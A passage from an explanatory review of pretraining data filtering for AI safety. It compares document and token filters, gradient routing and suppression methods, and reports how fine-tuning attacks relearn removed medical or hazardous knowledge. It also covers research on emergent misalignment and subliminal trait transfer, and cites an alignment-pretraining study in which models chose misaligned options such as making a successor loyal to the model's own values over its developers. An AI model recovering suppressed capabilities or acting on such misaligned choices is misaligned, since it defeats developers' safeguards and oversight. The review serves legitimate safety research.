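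At the largest size, token filtering raised the medical loss 3.0 times as much as the biology loss, and document filtering raised it 2.9 times as much. The ratios are also similar at the other sizes, and neither filter is consistently ahead. These figures suggest that token filtering is stronger but no more precise. The experiment doesn't refute Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less damage for the same effect, because a document filter strict enough to raise the medical loss by 3.04 might have raised the biology loss by much more than 1.01. It doesn't confirm the finding either, which would require repeating the sweep of thresholds for both filters and comparing models with equal medical loss.

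The difference in resistance is also smaller than the factor of almost nine in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Their models were bigger, the filters differed in strictness, and the attacks differed in detail, so the two results need not match. All these attacks use little text; about 0.23 million tokens is as much as two novels.

Reaching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed doesn't fully restore a filtered model's medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, the document-filtered model's deficit on medical exam answers had grown from 1.37 to 1.54 by that point, and the token-filtered model's had fallen only from 2.64 to 2.34. The attack had taught the models the style of medical papers before it taught them much medicine. Rathi and Radford also used loss on medical papers to decide when a filter was undone, so their figures probably understate how much training an attacker would need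 for usable knowledge.

### Training against documents or against tokens

A developer can also use the labels to control where a model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues directed what a model learned from biology articles into a chosen set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. On Wikipedia, this preserved more knowledge of other subjects than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, but it used compute less efficiently.

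Glarou and Jaggi's own method trains the model against the unwanted subject. They drop medical documents as before, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the most medical documents they removed, raising the model's loss on them. This adds about 2% to the compute. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects, and at 1.03 billion parameters the loss on retained web text ended only 0.01 above that of the unfiltered model.

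The method became much more effective as the models grew. Undoing it took 3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million, 14 times at 521 million and 20 times at 1.03 billion. Even for the largest model, this was only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining text, and every model eventually matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

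An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to decide the next step. Using separate averages for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps greatly reduced the damage to the neighbouring subject, biology. The smallest model's loss on biology papers rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones, and the method was about equally hard to undo either way. Sharing the averages also raised the medical loss far more, but nearly all of this extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

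Suppression, unlike filtering, seemed to work better on whole documents than on selected tokens. Glarou and Jaggi compared suppressing whole documents with suppressing only medical tokens within them, either all the tokens that a classifier labelled medical or only the highest-scoring fifth of tokens. In models with 113 million parameters, undoing whole-document suppression took 3.05 times as much text as undoing filtering alone. Undoing the two token versions took 2.43 and 2.94 times as much, at about the same general loss.

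Spillover was measured by dividing the rise in loss on biology papers by the rise on medical ones. This ratio was 1.11 for the whole-document version and 1.04 and 1.12 for the two token versions, so only one token version clearly spilled less. All three versions raised the loss more on biology papers than on medical ones. With a different optimiser, the three versions differed less in how hard they were to undo, ranging from 1.81 to 2.00 times as hard as filtering alone.

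This seems to contradict the experiment by Coalson and colleagues, in which penalising selected tokens did far less damage than penalising whole chunks of text. But the documents that Glarou and Jaggi suppressed were already about 71% medical, so selecting tokens within them could spare little harmless text. Errors in the token labels may also have weakened token-level suppression. Glarou and Jaggi expect that selecting tokens could be useful in a longer training run, which might use up the most medical documents and have to draw on more mixed ones. They also suggest combining suppression with token filtering, because their document filter leaves in medical passages that the model can learn from between ascent steps.

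## What limits filtering by passage: wrong labels and harm spread over a whole document

A passage filter needs a label for every token. A classifier that uses little compute can label medical text well because the vocabulary is distinctive. Filtering is harder when labels are poor or missing, and some kinds of harm may be spread over a whole document.

### Labelling tokens

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, not just "catheter".

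A small classifier was trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens, because running the autoencoder's 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining collection would have taken too much compute. Its F1 of 0.89 isn't comparable with the document classifier's 0.94, which measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4's labels for whole documents, while the 0.89 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels for tokens. The autoencoder makes systematic mistakes, so a classifier that judged every token correctly would still score below 1.

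Rathi and Radford then made the labels worse on purpose. They flipped each of the token classifier's labels with a fixed probability $r$ and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the error rate after flipping is:

$$e = (1-a)(1-r) + ar$$

The accuracy was 89%, so the error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping a tenth of them raised it to about 19%. The compute slowdown on medical text followed a power law in the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. An extra percentage point of error therefore reduces the slowdown much more for an accurate filter than for a poor one.

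A real classifier's mistakes may do more harm than random ones. Random label flips let through a little text from every part of medicine, but a real classifier is more likely to miss nearly all text of one kind, such as home remedies described in everyday words. The language model could then learn that topic well, and the classifier's average error rate wouldn't show the gap.

### Making do with poor labels

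A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold. Suppose this hides 99% of the harmful tokens and 30% of the harmless ones. The model then sees almost nothing about the unwanted subject, but it can learn most other things from the remaining 70% of harmless tokens if it is large enough and trains for long enough. Rathi and Radford found this pattern when they masked increasing shares of the text. With enough scale, the stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. But they also made the models worse at everything, and the harmless tokens that a low threshold hides probably come mostly from neighbouring subjects.

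Detailed token labels may not be necessary. For subjects harder than medicine, an autoencoder may not have suitable features, so Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. They were also slightly worse as filters and gained less from larger models.

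This is possible even though most words in a medical document are not medical. Words like "the" are just as common in other documents, so the classifier can't use them to tell the two kinds apart, but "catheter" occurs almost only in medical ones. A developer who has document labels could therefore use them to build a token filter. Such a filter would probably work less well for propaganda, which consists mostly of ordinary words.

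Token classifiers also learned better from a weak model's labels. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and then used those labels to train classifiers on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The larger token classifier was better than the small one that had labelled its training data, but the larger document classifier was consistently worse than its small counterpart, possibly because a document has hundreds of tokens but only one document label, which leaves a document classifier fewer examples over which mistakes can average out.

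Learning from weak labels could matter most for the largest models. In these experiments, the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the ones trained on the filtered text. Rathi and Radford point out that such a gap is harder to find as models grow, and a company training its most capable model yet has no better model to label its data.

### Training on harmful text without keeping what it teaches

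A filter treats all unlabelled text as harmless. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that depends less on complete labels. The model trains on the harmful text too, but the labelled harmful text mainly changes a small, reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

The method can also remove some of what the model learned from harmful text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved part predicts the labelled examples well, it also helps predict similar unlabelled ones. The model then gives their tokens a higher probability $p$, which shrinks the factor $1-p$ in the gradient and leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

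One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When some of the labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. With complete labels, filtering was more robust. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

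In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology with two documents. The loss on hazardous biology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

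On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues used a variant called selective gradient masking. Labelled harmful text passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved parameters. Text known to be harmless passes through with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

To measure how much the rest of the network learns from unlabelled text, researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.007. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from unlabelled text in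 the normal way.

In the largest of these models, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. This leakage is impressively low, but Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. Masking also made the model learn English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

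In the Wikipedia experiment, which is closer to the problem of mixed-content documents, the biology in an article about medicine counted as harmless. Selective gradient masking left the model knowing more about medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strict filter did, but less about biology than either filter did. The model therefore learned less from the biology inside other articles, even though no label marked those passages. However, the masking was no harder to undo than strict filtering, since both took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the weak filter.

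*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on larger models, with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the training data had no labels, the model with its modules removed predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, while a filtered model predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. With complete labels, the method matched filtering but did not beat it in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

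Even 60% leaves considerable ability, so the method reduces the problem of missing labels without solving it. It also complicates pretraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Related tokens and influential tokens

Even perfect labels would show only which tokens are related to a subject, meaning that they carry knowledge of it. A filter has to remove the influential tokens, which are those that improve the model's ability in the subject when it trains on them. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find related tokens. This worked well for medicine, but they think such a classifier could miss some highly influential tokens.

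The influence of a set of tokens $S$ can be defined as the increase in loss on a test of the capability when the model trains without them:

$$I(S) = L_{\text{test}}(\text{trained without } S) - L_{\text{test}}(\text{trained on everything})$$

Quirke and colleagues estimated this token by token in their fine-tuning experiment. But the influence of a set of tokens isn't always the sum of their individual influences. If two pages contain the same instructions, removing only one may change nothing, but removing both keeps the model from learning them.

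Some passages are harmful only in combination. For example, one chapter of a thriller might mention when a museum's guards change shift, and another might mention a skylight that doesn't lock. Together these details form a plan for a burglary, and removing either would spoil the plan. Similarly, an argument for violence can be made of steps that each sound reasonable. A classifier that scores each chapter of the thriller separately is unlikely to flag either, but one that reads the whole book might detect the combination, and the developer could then mask a single sentence. Developers can therefore choose how much text the classifier reads separately from how much the filter removes.

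Reading whole documents doesn't help when the pieces of a dangerous fact are in different documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, which no single flip reveals. To keep a model from working out a dangerous fact in this way, a developer would have to remove more and more ordinary science. Cloud and colleagues argue that filtering broadly enough to prevent such inferences about biological weapons could make a model useless at biology.

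### Dispositions

It is even harder to say which passage gives a model a tendency such as deceiving people. A novel about a machine that deceives its makers may affect a model's predictions about how AI systems behave, although each sentence only describes an event.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by filtering whole documents. They used a blocklist to drop documents about AI and sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. In other versions, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly. They then gave the 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios with two options, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model's own values.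 The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI dropped | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Dropping the documents clearly helped, and it hardly changed average performance on general benchmarks after chatbot training. Adding good examples helped much more, and doing both was about as effective as adding the examples alone. Before chatbot training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option at a rate close to the 50% expected from random choices, so it had only a weak tendency in either direction. After all the models had been trained as chatbots and told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered one still chose that option 34% of the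 time, and the one with good examples 9%. The scenarios were simple, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

The blocklist removed favourable, neutral and hostile writing about AI, so the experiment doesn't show which documents or passages mattered. A passage filter might also remove useful text. In many of the added documents, an AI system considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. If a filter cut the description of that action, the document would show the system behaving well but not considering the alternative. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse than the one given good examples partly because it had rarely seen such decisions.

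Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to dispositions, but they tested only medicine. The closest tests of token filtering for dispositions come from fine-tuning. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied emergent misalignment, using a model that behaved badly in general after training on bad medical advice. They measured which tokens in the advice had become more likely after that training. They then fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same advice, leaving out of the loss the 40% of tokens whose likelihood had risen most.

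| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Most of the highest-scoring tokens were not medical. In Llama, they included words that expressed unjustified confidence, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". A classifier for medical or dangerous text would have marked the wrong words. In Qwen, confident words seemed important largely because they were less predictable.

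This is the best evidence so far that token filtering can change a disposition, but it is preliminary. Masud and Parvez ran each condition once, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The top 40% of tokens also accounted for more of the loss than a random 40%, so the model may have behaved better partly because it learned less from the advice. The method also requires a misaligned model, so a developer who wanted to use it in pretraining would have to train one first.

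Removing the visibly harmful parts of a document can fail to prevent misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic records of AI agents using software tools became misaligned even when the harmful actions had been cut from the records. The researchers suspect that the tendency was spread throughout the records, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the steps. Sometimes there are no harmful parts to remove. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports unsafe and discriminatory responses from models fine-tuned on examples that were acceptable in their original context.

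A trait can even pass from one model to another through text unrelated to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another model on the lists. The second model picked up the preference. The researchers tried to prevent this by removing either whole lists or single tokens, chosen by their estimated influence.

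Choosing tokens generally worked better than choosing lists, but neither was reliable. Training on only the most influential 10% of tokens produced the full effect for one model's preference for dogs, but the ranking was much less accurate for elephants in the same model. Masking the top-ranked tokens reduced the preference for dogs faster than removing lists did, but removing many lists eventually reduced it further. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences also passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when those sentences contradicted the preferences. Most of the evidence for this effect so far comes from pairs of models that share the same origin, and it is mainly a concern for developers who train on text written by a related model.

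Documents that seem relevant to a disposition may not cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features of a model's internal activity that could make the model misaligned when amplified. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. A filter that dropped every villain story could therefore lose a lot of fiction for little benefit, although a short fine-tuning run may not show what such stories do over all of pretraining.

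### Choosing the unit

For knowledge, the choice depends largely on how much of the document is harmful, how much of the harmful part the filter can find, and how valuable the rest is. Suppose a share $q$ of a document's tokens is harmful and a passage filter removes a fraction $r$ of them, with hardly any mistakes on the harmless ones. Let $c$ be the damage from training on one harmful token and $v$ the value of one harmless token. Dropping the document loses $(1-q)v$ per token, while filtering it by passage leaves damage of $q(1-r)c$. Dropping it is better when:

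$$\frac{c}{v} > \frac{1-q}{q(1-r)}$$

At 90% recall, the right-hand side is about 320 for the chemistry article, which is 3% harmful, and about 7 for a document that is 60% harmful. At 99% recall, both numbers are ten times as large. A sensible filter could therefore cut flagged passages from mostly harmless documents and drop whole documents when it flags a large share of their text.

If the developer has plenty of equally good text to replace the document, $v$ is close to zero and dropping it is the simpler choice. The same applies when nearly every affected document is about the unwanted subject throughout. Training against whole documents also makes sense in that case, and Glarou and Jaggi did this with documents that were mostly medical. Filtering by passage is more useful when the neighbouring subjects are valuable and text about them is scarce, provided that the classifier can find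 the harmful passages. If many labels are missing, a lower threshold or selective gradient masking may be better than ordinary filtering by document or by passage.

The formula doesn't work for harm that exists only in combination, because it adds up the damage token by token. It also can't be used for most dispositions, because nobody can yet say in advance which tokens to count as harmful. For now, dropping whole documents is the only way to filter pretraining data for dispositions that has experimental support, and adding good examples worked better in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.
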